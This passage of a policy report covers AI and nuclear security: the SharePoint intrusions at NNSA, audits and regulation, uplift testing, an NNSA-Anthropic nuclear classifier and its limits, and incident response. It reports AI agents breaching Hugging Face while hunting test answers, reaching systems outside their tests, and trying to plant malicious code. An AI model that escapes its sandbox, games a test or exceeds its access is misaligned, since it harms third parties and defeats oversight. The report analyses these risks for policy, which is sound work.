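An intrusion into NNSA shows that attackers can reach the nuclear enterprise through flaws in ordinary office software. In July 2025 attackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing program, to break into hundreds of organisations. Microsoft said three Chinese groups were using the flaws as early as 7 July (Salem 2025, *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*). Cyber Daily reported, citing the Energy Department's spokesman, that the attack began affecting the department, including NNSA, on 18 July.

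The damage appears to have been small. The spokesman said the attack had affected very few systems, partly because the department mostly used Microsoft's cloud service. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) cites an unnamed source who said no sensitive or classified information was known to be compromised.

Attackers also used SharePoint flaws to enter NNSA's Kansas City plant, which supplies about 80% of the non-nuclear parts in American nuclear weapons. Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws* dates the breach to August and says the attackers may have been Chinese state hackers or Russian criminals. Eberly's *U.S. Nuclear Supply Chain Exposed in Cyberattack on Key Facility* dates it to July and reports that the attackers reached office systems but not the machinery. Keeping the machinery separate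 from office systems has become more important since then, because the plant has finished a two-year upgrade that put digital tools and live data across all its manufacturing areas.

Suspected Russian hackers also got into NNSA's unclassified systems in 2020 (Fortune, 2020). No public evidence shows that AI played a part in either intrusion, but AI could change how often such flaws are found and how many groups can exploit them before a patch exists.

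### What auditors found

GAO identified serious gaps in NNSA's defences three years before the SharePoint attack. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) examined six basic practices, such as assigning responsibility for cyber risk and monitoring it continuously.

| Systems | What GAO found in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary computers, including those used for weapon design | NNSA had fully adopted four of the six practices, and its contractors three |
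| Factory equipment and building controls | NNSA had fully adopted none |
| Computers in weapons or in contact with them | NNSA had adopted most, but had no strategy for the specific threats |

Contractors were also supposed to check their subcontractors' security, but three of the seven didn't think their contracts required it.

GAO now lists all nine of its recommendations as implemented. NNSA wrote a strategy for weapon computers in 2023, worked out what it would need to protect factory equipment, and issued a directive in September 2024 that covers subcontractors. This is real progress, but most of it consists of plans and instructions. NNSA can do what GAO asked without anyone having tested the systems against a skilled attacker. The SharePoint intrusions came less than a year after the directive.

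More recent audits cover the whole Energy Department, so they can't show how NNSA compares with the rest. The inspector general made 63 recommendations about the department's unclassified systems in 2024, and 44 were still open the following year, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Inspector General says NNSA fixed some weaknesses in unclassified cyber program* (2025). The DOE Office of Inspector General issued 33 findings in its reviews for fiscal year 2025, and 13 of them repeated problems from the year before. In December 2025, the inspector general said there was no department-wide framework for governing AI and cybersecurity, MeriTalk reported. Another audit in May 2026 made 11 recommendations, and the department accepted them all, according to ExecutiveGov.

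Unfixed findings matter more as AI improves. A weakness that an auditor has reported twice is usually one that an agent could find too.

### Rules for civil plants

The main American rule on cyber security at power reactors dates from 2009. It requires operators to protect digital systems that affect safety, security or emergency response against attacks up to the level set in the design basis threat. Many operators put their most important systems behind one-way links, which let data out but nothing in.

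Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets the results a site's security plan must achieve and lets the operator choose the methods. It can also prosecute, and in 2024 a court fined Sellafield Ltd, which runs Britain's largest nuclear site, £332,500 for cyber security failings over four years. ONR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the failings.

The IAEA publishes detailed guidance on computer security, which it last revised substantially in 2021, but each state decides whether to follow it.

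| Rules or guidance | Binding? | AI used by attackers | AI installed in a plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cyber rule, 2009 | Yes, for power reactors | Covered if the attack is within the design basis threat | Treated like other digital systems |
| British security principles | Through each site's approved plan | Covered if the threat assessment includes it | Treated like other digital systems |
| IAEA guidance, 2021 | No | Depends on each state's threat assessment | General advice on digital systems |
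| Canadian, British and US principles, 2024 | No | Not their subject | Their main subject, but with little on security |

These rules don't need to mention AI to cover an attacker who uses it, because a plant has to keep intruders out whatever tools they have. The weakness is that the threat assessments may be out of date. If officials last updated them when only a few states could mount a sophisticated attack, a plant could comply fully and still be unprepared for a criminal group with a good AI agent. Outsiders can't check whether the assessments are current because the details are secret. The American rules may also change, because President Trump ordered the NRC in May 2025 to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and to cut unnecessary burdens in its security requirements.

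Case Lackner and Zarka find that regulators have paid more attention to the safety of AI inside nuclear plants than to its security. An AI tool could therefore pass a review for accidental failures without anyone checking how an attacker might make it fail. Ordinary cybersecurity rules limit who can access the tool, but they offer less protection if someone tampered with its training data before the plant bought it. About 40% of operating reactors already have some digital control systems, so these risks will become more pressing if operators start adding AI to those systems.

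### Suppliers

Case Lackner and Zarka wrote their study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation after a workshop with 23 experts in January 2025. One of their main conclusions is that a plant can reduce the risk from its suppliers but can't eliminate it, because nobody can trace every component and piece of software to its origin. Changing suppliers may not help, because competing products can depend on the same parts. Nvidia, for example, held 70% to 90% of the market for AI chips at the end of 2024.

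Counterfeit parts were a problem for the nuclear industry long before AI. Government auditors reported in 1990 that over 60% of American nuclear plants had or were suspected of having counterfeit or substandard parts. Most counterfeiters only want money, but Case Lackner and Zarka worry that a saboteur could also supply counterfeit parts, using AI to forge test results and quality certificates or to invent a supplier's staff. In 2024 a North Korean hacker used a false identity to get a job at an American security training firm, despite video interviews and a background check.

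Staff can also give away information by accident. An engineer who pastes purchasing records into a commercial chatbot may reveal which company makes a plant's pumps. Managers may not know how often this happens. In a McKinsey survey of businesses in general, executives estimated that 4% of employees used AI for at least 30% of their daily work, but about three times that share of employees said they did.

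Case Lackner and Zarka thought in April 2025 that AI would mostly improve existing kinds of attack and was unlikely to create new ones. The first point still fits what the NCSC sees in real attacks, but the second looks dated after the Zero Energy result, in which the models devised new techniques when familiar ones failed. Their warning about workload has also held up well. A security team that has to investigate many more attacks is more likely to miss a dangerous one, even if few of them are dangerous.

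### AI for defence

Defenders can use the same abilities, and they have some advantages over attackers. They know how their network is built, can examine software that outsiders never see, and can repair a flaw before anyone exploits it. A nuclear operator could build a copy of its network and have an AI agent attack it every week. Each attack would cost a few hundred dollars if the costs were similar to those of Zero Energy. AI can also look for forged certificates and weak points among suppliers. The British government is already testing frontier models in its own cyber defence.

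The copy would need to be properly isolated. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests during security testing in the summer of 2026. An agent that escaped from a test into a working plant could cause the disruption it was meant to help prevent.

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that attackers will benefit more from AI for now because they can use it more freely. They can let an agent try things and accept that some will fail, while defenders risk breaking a live system if they let an agent change it, and usually need permission from several people first. Defenders in nuclear organisations are especially constrained because the tests and approvals that slow down repairs also prevent accidents.

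AI is likely to help nuclear defenders most with finding flaws and spotting intruders, and least with repairs, which still require engineers, money and time when the equipment can be switched off. The Energy Department lost more than 3,500 employees in 2025, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General (2025).

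## Misuse of AI for nuclear theft, sabotage or weapons

AI could also help a criminal or terrorist group steal nuclear material, damage a plant so that it releases radiation, or build a weapon, even if the group never attacks a nuclear network. To judge that danger, a government has to know how much a model would help such a group. This requires access to the model and knowledge of what the group would need to learn, and few organisations have both.

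### What counts as uplift

How much an AI model helps an attacker depends on what the attacker could have learned without it. A chatbot that repeats information from a library book adds almost nothing, even if its answer looks alarming. A good test therefore compares people who have the model with similar people who have only books and a search engine.

The result depends on what testers allow the second group to use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021. For one of its thresholds, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. A fixed date is sensible because if testers compared each model with the one released six months earlier, each increase in uplift could look harmless while the total increase grew large. NIST's method for measuring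 uplift is still a draft.

AI's help matters most at the step that holds attackers back. If a group has no way to carry out a plan, better planning does not raise its chance of success. Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that a group has a 20% chance of making a workable plan and then a 1% chance of carrying it out, for a 0.2% chance of success overall. If AI doubles the chance of a workable plan, the overall chance rises to 0.4%. One analyst could say that AI doubles the risk, and another that it adds 0.2 percentage points. AI could also raise the total risk by encouraging more groups to try, even if each group's chance of success stayed the same.

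### Why the material matters more than the knowledge

Fissile material is the hardest part of a bomb to get because enriching uranium or producing plutonium takes an industrial programme that only states have managed. A terrorist group would have to steal the material or get it from someone who had stolen it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Lackner and Kara (2025) think such a group probably couldn't build a modern weapon. But they say that with enough material it might manage a crude device using public information. If they are right, an AI model would add little by explaining bomb physics and could help more with getting past a site's security.

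An international convention puts the most sensitive material in Category I, which starts at 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. States keep most of it behind armed guards and fortified barriers. A saboteur at a power plant needs neither this material nor a weapon, but would have to defeat several safety systems to cause a large release of radiation. Theft and sabotage may therefore be more immediate concerns than a chatbot that designs a bomb.

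Nuclear security has failed even without AI. In 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into NNSA's Y-12 site in Tennessee and reached the wall of the building that stores highly enriched uranium. In 2014 someone, probably an insider, wrecked the turbine of the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium. The reactor stayed shut for more than four months, though no radiation escaped. Any measure of how much AI adds to the threat has to start from what determined people could already do, which was more than the security plans at these sites had allowed for.

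### The Vienna consultations

In 2025 the Vienna Center and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, brought AI developers and nuclear security specialists together in two virtual meetings, in July and October. The two groups had previously had little contact. The organizers also consulted other experts separately. Lackner and Kara divide an attack into three phases.

| Phase | What the attackers do | How much experts thought AI could help |
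|---|---|---|
| Target selection | Compare facilities and choose one | A lot, by combining scattered public information |
| Planning and skill building | Write a detailed plan and learn the skills it needs | A lot, for the same reason |
| Execution | Carry out the attack | Less, because the highest-risk sites would probably still require physical access |

The experts worried most about public documents. Civil nuclear companies and regulators publish a great deal of information in licence applications, environmental reviews and court cases. Most attackers couldn't use it because it was too long and technical, but a frontier model can read and summarise it for them. The experts expected this to help attackers choose weaker targets and plan faster more than it would help them create new kinds of attack. Some were unsure how much the newest models added, because older software could also sift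 through large amounts of data.

*Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, the Frontier Model Forum's own account of the work, also says that AI may accelerate existing threats. It argues that nuclear sites have an advantage over biology and ordinary computer networks because an attacker must get through several independent physical and digital barriers. It also says that specialists can identify dangerous knowledge more easily in biology or chemistry than in nuclear security, where most of the danger lies in getting past a particular site's defences. Testing those defences may therefore be more useful than testing models. Neither publication covers military sites' command systems or the AI tools that plants install themselves.

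Lackner and Kara conclude that AI companies and the nuclear sector have to share responsibility, but that most of it will fall on the nuclear sector. Their reasoning is sound, even though the conclusion suits the companies, whose industry body paid for the workshops. A company can't block every innocent-looking question about a plant whose weaknesses it doesn't know. Lackner and Kara give companies the narrower job of stopping their models from reconstructing sensitive details that aren't public, and want regulators and operators to plan for attackers who get AI help anyway.

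Neither publication reports an experiment, so they show what specialists believe about uplift but don't measure it. For cyber attacks, the Zero Energy result has also weakened the prediction that AI would add few new kinds of attack.

Lackner and Kara suggest that states reconsider how much they publish about nuclear facilities. Publishing less would make planning harder for future attackers, but people have already copied many of the old documents. Residents and independent engineers also use these documents to find safety problems, so a government that withheld too much could make a plant more secure against attack but leave some of those problems unnoticed.

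### Companies have the models and governments have the secrets

An AI company testing its model for nuclear uplift doesn't know the right answers to check the model's responses against. Governments and operators keep a plant's weaknesses secret, which the Frontier Model Forum says makes it hard for companies to design realistic tests or decide how much risk is too much. OpenAI says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

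Government specialists can tell whether a model has answered a nuclear question correctly, but they need the AI company's cooperation to test the model before release or with its safeguards removed. If they find a dangerous answer, they may be unable to tell the company what makes it dangerous without revealing a secret.

Of the publicly known efforts to solve this, the one by NNSA and Anthropic has gone furthest. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and to include the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Firstpost reported that Anthropic disclosed no findings when it announced the work. This secrecy is reasonable,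 since a list of the model's correct answers would be useful to an attacker, but it means that outsiders don't know how much nuclear risk the tests found.

### The NNSA classifier

After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it could legally share outside government. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program meant to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

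Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) tested a classifier that detects concerning nuclear conversations with AI on more than 300 invented prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear*. They used invented prompts because NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic would not share its users' conversations. The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

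Those three figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were worrying. In real use almost all conversations are harmless, so false alarms matter much more than the test suggests. If there were about 300 prompts, only around 80 were harmless. Even with no false alarms on those 80, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%, by the rule of three. The classifier later flagged harmless conversations about events in the Middle East, but a second program that reviewed several flagged conversations together correctly cleared them.

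The classifier missed 5% of worrying prompts, but this may matter less in practice because someone working on a weapon would have to ask many questions, and a single flag could be enough to prompt an investigation. There is some evidence that the classifier works in real use. Anthropic's staff tested Claude with deliberately worrying questions without knowing that the classifier was running, and it caught those questions. But in 2025 it was still experimental and monitored only part of Claude's traffic.

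Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. This is a strong objection to any claim that the classifier prevents nuclear secrets from leaking. It is weaker if the danger comes from combining public facts, as the experts in the Vienna consultations feared. But those experts worried mainly about attacks on facilities, and Anthropic's description of the classifier covers only weapons development. The best-documented safeguard may therefore cover the area where AI adds least to the risk, though Anthropic's other safeguards may catch some questions about attacking a plant.

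The partnership's current status is unclear. In early 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. In March, an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and uses of its products (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Anthropic can run the classifier without NNSA, but it would need the agency's help to update the warning signs or check newer models against secret information. The dispute over military contracts may have interrupted one of the few known tests of nuclear uplift.

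### CAISI's agreements and the June order

In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, which it has since renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, some of them unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Companies often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, which let it test what a model could do for someone who bypassed them. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies take part through a task force.

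In principle this solves the information problem, because the company can supply the model and NNSA can supply people who know the secrets. But the NIST announcement doesn't mention testing models for nuclear risks, and CAISI can no longer publish its model assessments. Outsiders can't tell whether any of the 40 evaluations concerned nuclear material, plants or weapons.

The US government has a clearer plan for testing AI models' cyber abilities. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up classified tests of these abilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). If a model is capable enough, the government asks its developer for access up to 30 days before the first trusted outside partners get it. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and the Federation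 wants independent research centres to check this work. These tests could indirectly help protect nuclear plants from hackers, but the Federation describes no similar programme for theft, physical sabotage or weapons development.

### What companies promise

Several AI companies have set levels of ability at which they plan to strengthen a model's safeguards. These thresholds focus less on nuclear weapons than on biological and chemical ones.

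OpenAI has risk tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats together, but it says it mainly builds safeguards against chemical and biological threats, and its higher tiers describe only those two. In a 2025 update to a separate safety framework, OpenAI listed nuclear and radiological risks as a research topic because they didn't yet meet its criteria for regular tracking. Some of its other rules could still apply to an attack on a nuclear plant, because it has separate tiers for cyber attacks and defines severe harm to include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs over $1 billion.

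Anthropic's thresholds once covered radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical and biological ones. The threshold table in the July 2026 version of its policy lists only chemical and biological weapons. Another entry covers AI that could greatly speed up research in fields such as weapons development, but Anthropic says its tests for that threshold currently focus on research into AI.

The companies have a good reason for these priorities. A model's knowledge can matter more for biological weapons, because someone who learns how to make one may face fewer physical barriers than someone who learns how to make a nuclear weapon. OpenAI cites fissile material and specialised equipment as barriers to nuclear weapons. But this argument applies mainly to terrorists and criminals. A state with enrichment plants can make its own fissile material, and engineering advice might save it time.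 In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately well-resourced state weapons programmes, but the 2026 table has no direct nuclear equivalent.

Without a nuclear threshold, a company has not committed in advance to act on any test result. It could still respond to a warning from NNSA, but it would have to decide how while under pressure to release the model.

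### Models that anyone can run

Company safeguards don't protect against misuse of open-weight models. Developers publish the numbers that make these models work, so anyone with suitable computers can run and change them. Lackner and Kara warn that users can easily disable the models' safeguards. Developers also can't see private conversations or suspend accounts. If a government finds a dangerous ability after release, it can't recall the copies.

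A developer could leave sensitive material out of the training data, but the Frontier Model Forum says researchers still don't know how well this works. Filtering would be especially difficult for plant security, because much of the worrying information comes from public documents that are also useful for legitimate work. CAISI can still evaluate an open-weight model, but mainly to tell nuclear operators what to expect. These limits are the strongest reason for putting most of the responsibility on the nuclear sector.

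### The design basis threat

A design basis threat is a government's description of the attackers a nuclear site must be able to withstand, including their number, abilities and equipment. Plant operators have a duty to plan for these attackers, and the government is responsible for anything worse.

American power reactors must be protected against a defined level of attack, called the design basis threat. The public part of the rule assumes well-trained attackers who know which equipment to target and have help from an insider, and since 2007 it has explicitly included cyber attack. But another regulation exempts plants from providing specific protection against attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. If a foreign state used AI agents to attack a reactor, the federal government would therefore have to provide much of the defence. The Energy Department sets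 a separate design basis threat for nuclear weapons sites.

No international rule sets how often a state must revise its design basis threat, though the IAEA recommends that states review it continuously. In the United States, major changes have followed attacks and have come much more slowly than changes in AI models. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission added vehicle bombs to the threat in August 1994, about a year and a half after the first bombing of the World Trade Center and a car intrusion at the Three Mile Island plant. It strengthened the requirements again in April 2003, about 19 months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and gave plants until October 2004 to comply.

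No government appears to have announced a change to its design basis threat because of AI. This is weak evidence that none has changed it, because a government could revise the secret details without saying so. Britain has come closest in public with its National Risk Register, published in July 2026, which lists AI-enhanced cyber attacks and insider threats among the dangers to civil nuclear plants, according to Pashby (2026), in *UK’s nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats*. The register shows that officials recognise the problem, but it doesn't set the level of attack a plant must withstand.

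A design basis threat that already includes attackers who know the plant and have inside help might need only small changes, because an AI that supplies such knowledge doesn't make those attackers much stronger. But AI could make them more common and help them deceive staff or recruit an insider. Countries that assume less capable attackers would have more to revise. Lackner and Kara argue that a fixed checklist can't keep up with frontier AI. They recommend planning for physical and cyber attacks together, better control of data, and training against AI-assisted deception.

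Regulators could also directly measure how much AI helps attackers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stages mock attacks at American nuclear power plants at least every three years. It could have two equally skilled teams plan an attack on the same site, one with a frontier AI model and one without, and ask security specialists to judge the plans without knowing which team had used the model. The teams would need secure computers and staff with security clearances, and a few exercises would give only a rough answer. But officials would learn more about the danger to real plants from this comparison than from a chatbot's score on physics questions.

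## Who would respond to an AI incident

To limit the damage when prevention fails, a government must find out quickly, have the legal power to act, and be able to reach people with the right skills within hours. The United States has long-standing arrangements for ordinary hacking and for radiation leaks. These arrangements are less suited to an AI agent that breaks into a network without being told to, as happened in the summer of 2026.

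### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) describes this as the first publicly known incident of its kind. The models did little damage, reaching a limited set of internal data and some login credentials, which Hugging Face then cancelled.

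When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, Hugging Face understood what was happening before OpenAI did. It detected and stopped the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and described it in public. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later. In its July statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its own security team had discovered "anomalous activity". Both accounts can be true if the team noticed the activity but didn't connect it with Hugging Face.

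OpenAI also had an earlier warning. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June, but staff on call decided that they didn't need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, later published an analysis of the incident, but it didn't cover the June decision because OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July.

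OpenAI's July statement mentions contact with Hugging Face, the owners of other affected accounts, the maker of a flawed software product, outside advisers and its own safety committee. It doesn't mention telling any government about the incident, though OpenAI may have done so privately.

The House cybersecurity committee asked for a briefing on 3 August, 13 days after the public disclosure, according to Reuters' *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI’s AI agent security breach* (2026). Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September, according to Solender and Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. OpenAI had until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over documents, according to The News International's *OpenAI faces senate probe after Rogue AI agents breach Hugging Face* (2026). Such inquiries can lead to better laws, but they come too late to contain an intruder.

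California already had a law for AI incidents, SB 53, but the state said this incident didn't meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law. After the break-in, the company asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The public may know about this case mainly because it had an outside victim. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whom CNAS cites, points out that companies are under less pressure to disclose incidents that stay inside their own systems. An OpenAI employee told *TIME* that related incidents had "been happening for a while" internally. Another company, Anthropic, had an agent that tried to plant malicious code in open-source software, according to Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*.

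### An agent in a nuclear contractor's network

Suppose an American AI company discovers that an agent it was testing has entered the office network of a firm that makes parts for nuclear weapons and copied some files without the firm noticing. No known incident has gone this far.

| Step | Present US position | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company tells the government | No general federal duty, and state laws probably don't apply | Voluntary |
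| The contractor tells the government | Required, once the contractor knows | Settled |
| One body takes the lead | Clear roles for the break-in, but not for the AI model | Settled for the network, missing for the model |
| Someone stops the model | The company can; no federal law appears to let an agency simply order it | Voluntary |
| Nuclear commanders hear about it | Depends on internal procedures | Not public |
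| A rival state hears about it | The president's choice in this case | Voluntary |

**Telling the government.** Defence contractors must report a cyber incident affecting protected military information within 72 hours of discovering it. NNSA's contractors report to the Energy Department under the department's own rules. Civil power reactors have one hour to tell the NRC about a cyber attack that has harmed their safety, security or emergency systems. These deadlines don't help much while only the AI company knows about an intrusion, because the contractor's deadline is counted from when the contractor discovers it.

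The AI company could wait to report the incident, since California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Most of the incidents that count involve harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The law firm O'Melveny lists one exception, for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. If the agent had only copied drawings, the company could probably argue that the law didn't apply, as California did about Hugging Face. If the company did report the incident, the state could pass the information to the federal government but wouldn't have to. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that also cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating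 the Frontier* (2026).

Most AI companies would probably call the FBI if they discovered an intrusion into a nuclear contractor, because hiding it would be very risky. The more realistic danger is that they would lose hours while lawyers discussed liability. CNAS (2025) describes one frontier developer that was reportedly advised by lawyers not to work with the government even on tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks. After an intrusion, an AI company's own records might also contain secret weapons information. Deleting it could destroy evidence, but letting engineers without clearances study it could spread it further.

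Two bills in Congress would reduce the company's discretion. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026 by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require companies to disclose significant incidents. The Senate committee's defence bill has a 72-hour rule for companies with large military AI contracts.

Broader reporting duties apply in some other nuclear states. European Union law, which applies in France, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission. Since November 2025, China has required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within an hour. Neither rule was written for a nuclear weapons network, and secret military rules may matter more.

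A 2016 presidential directive divides the work after a major cyber incident. The FBI investigates, the Department of Homeland Security helps the victim, mainly through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the director of national intelligence coordinates intelligence support. Senior officials also meet regularly in a Cyber Response Group, which can set up a joint team for a particular emergency. According to the Center for a New American Security, it did so in 2020 after the SolarWinds breach, in which suspected Russian hackers entered the National Nuclear Security Administration's systems.

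That settles who deals with the contractor's network, but somebody also has to work out what the agent was trying to do, whether copies of it are still running and whether it has entered other networks. CAISI has suitable experts, but only a small staff and no power to give orders. The National Security Agency decides which models need classified cyber tests. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, deals with the leading AI companies. So many agencies have some part in AI security that Horizon Launchpad has published a guide to them, *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, but a company reporting an urgent incident shouldn't need a guide to find out whom to call.

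**Stopping the model.** The company can switch off its own agent faster than any agency could. But the decision of 27 June shows that staff may see a warning and let a test continue, and the government's emergency powers are a poor backup:

- CISA can order federal civilian agencies to fix or disconnect a system within hours or days. Its orders don't cover military and intelligence systems, for which the National Security Agency has similar powers. Neither power is aimed at a model running in a private company's data centre.
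- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act applies only to threats that come largely from abroad, so it fits an American company's mistake badly.
- The Defense Production Act gives the president broad influence over industry, but CNAS noted that its key powers had expired by November 2025 and that Congress hadn't renewed them.

The government can improvise, as it did in 2026 when the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline. But that took a political struggle inside the administration, and an AI agent could do a lot of damage during such a delay. *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages*, from Rep. Lieu's office, calls for mandatory standards for developing frontier models and a "kill switch". A power to shut down any model would be risky because hospitals or the military might depend on that model. A narrower power to halt a company's internal tests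 would have covered the Hugging Face case with much less risk.

Officials might not know that the model involved in an incident existed. One of the models that entered Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype, more capable than any model OpenAI was selling. CNAS says the government has no oversight of models that companies use only internally, and it wants the White House to extend its June 2026 testing order to powerful internal models.

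The Pentagon has urgent procedures for reporting accidents with nuclear weapons, with code words such as "Broken Arrow". A break-in at a supplier's office wouldn't obviously trigger them. News of it would probably reach NNSA or a Pentagon cyber centre first, and someone there would have to decide to tell nuclear commanders at STRATCOM. Public rules don't show who makes that decision or how fast. The decision matters because commanders who saw a second odd event the same night, such as a failed communications link, might treat the two as a coordinated attack.

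In this case the United States would have no obvious duty to tell Russia or China. A 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow requires immediate notice of signs of interference with missile-warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. But this incident involves a parts maker rather than a warning system, and China isn't a party to the agreement.

The more urgent problem is that Washington might blame a rival by mistake. Hugging Face knew for days that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. If a nuclear contractor had been in that position, officials might have spent those days suspecting Russian or Chinese intelligence, and might have retaliated. It would be worse if an American company's agent entered a Chinese nuclear network, because Washington would have to persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the intrusion. *Preserving security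 in a world with powerful AI* calls rogue AI a blind spot in security doctrine, because defence planning assumes that a human adversary is behind an attack.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

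The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed some with the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. By 31 December, each company should have a team to monitor model safety, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

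These five commitments could help, but none of them is a promise to report incidents to the government. A dedicated monitoring team might have taken the June alert at OpenAI more seriously, and an auditor could check whether such an alert reaches somebody with the authority to stop a test. In the hypothetical case, the AI company would be more likely to notice early what its agent was doing, but it could still choose whom to tell.

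### Who could arrive within hours

The experts needed for the hypothetical case would have to understand AI agents, intrusions and the contractor's networks, and some would need security clearances. In a 2025 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the Institute for Law & AI and Cambridge ERA, O'Brien and colleagues describe seven AI-related crises that could plausibly occur within two to five years. In one, a deployed defence system fails and causes unintended military escalation. They warn that ordinary federal hiring would be far too slow for such a crisis.

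Their main proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps of outside experts who already have clearances and have agreed to serve when called. They also propose "zero-hour" contracts, which settle pay and legal terms in advance so a company or university team can start immediately. Agencies would also list the AI security experts they already employ, which would cost little and might identify people at the nuclear laboratories who would otherwise be overlooked.

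CNAS put more weight on coordination in its November 2025 report. It recommended making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks, with proper funding, and creating a group under the White House science office and the National Security Council to bring the security agencies together. To improve monitoring, it proposed stronger protection for whistleblowers and a plan for compulsory information-sharing and testing in case voluntary arrangements failed. It also recommended preparing playbooks that list the powers available in each kind of AI crisis. These would need regular updates to avoid going out of date like the national plan for cyber incidents, which dates from 2016. A draft revision of that plan, published in late 2024, was still not final a year later.

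The government has adopted some of this. Trump's June 2026 memorandum establishes an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of "top non-governmental experts", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). This is very close to what O'Brien and colleagues proposed. ExecutiveGov reported that the federal personnel office has to start setting it up. ARI's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI* describes the reserve as recognition that surge capacity is a national security need. However, it will be useful in an emergency only once its members have clearances and settled contracts, and somebody is authorised to call them. The America First Policy Institute has proposed a separate part-time reserve of technical staff, which Congress would have to create.

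The administration has departed from CNAS's proposal on the lead agency. The Super Intelligence Force resembles the coordinating group that CNAS wanted, but the director of national intelligence chairs it. Its published December commitments concern company controls, not emergencies.

### Practice

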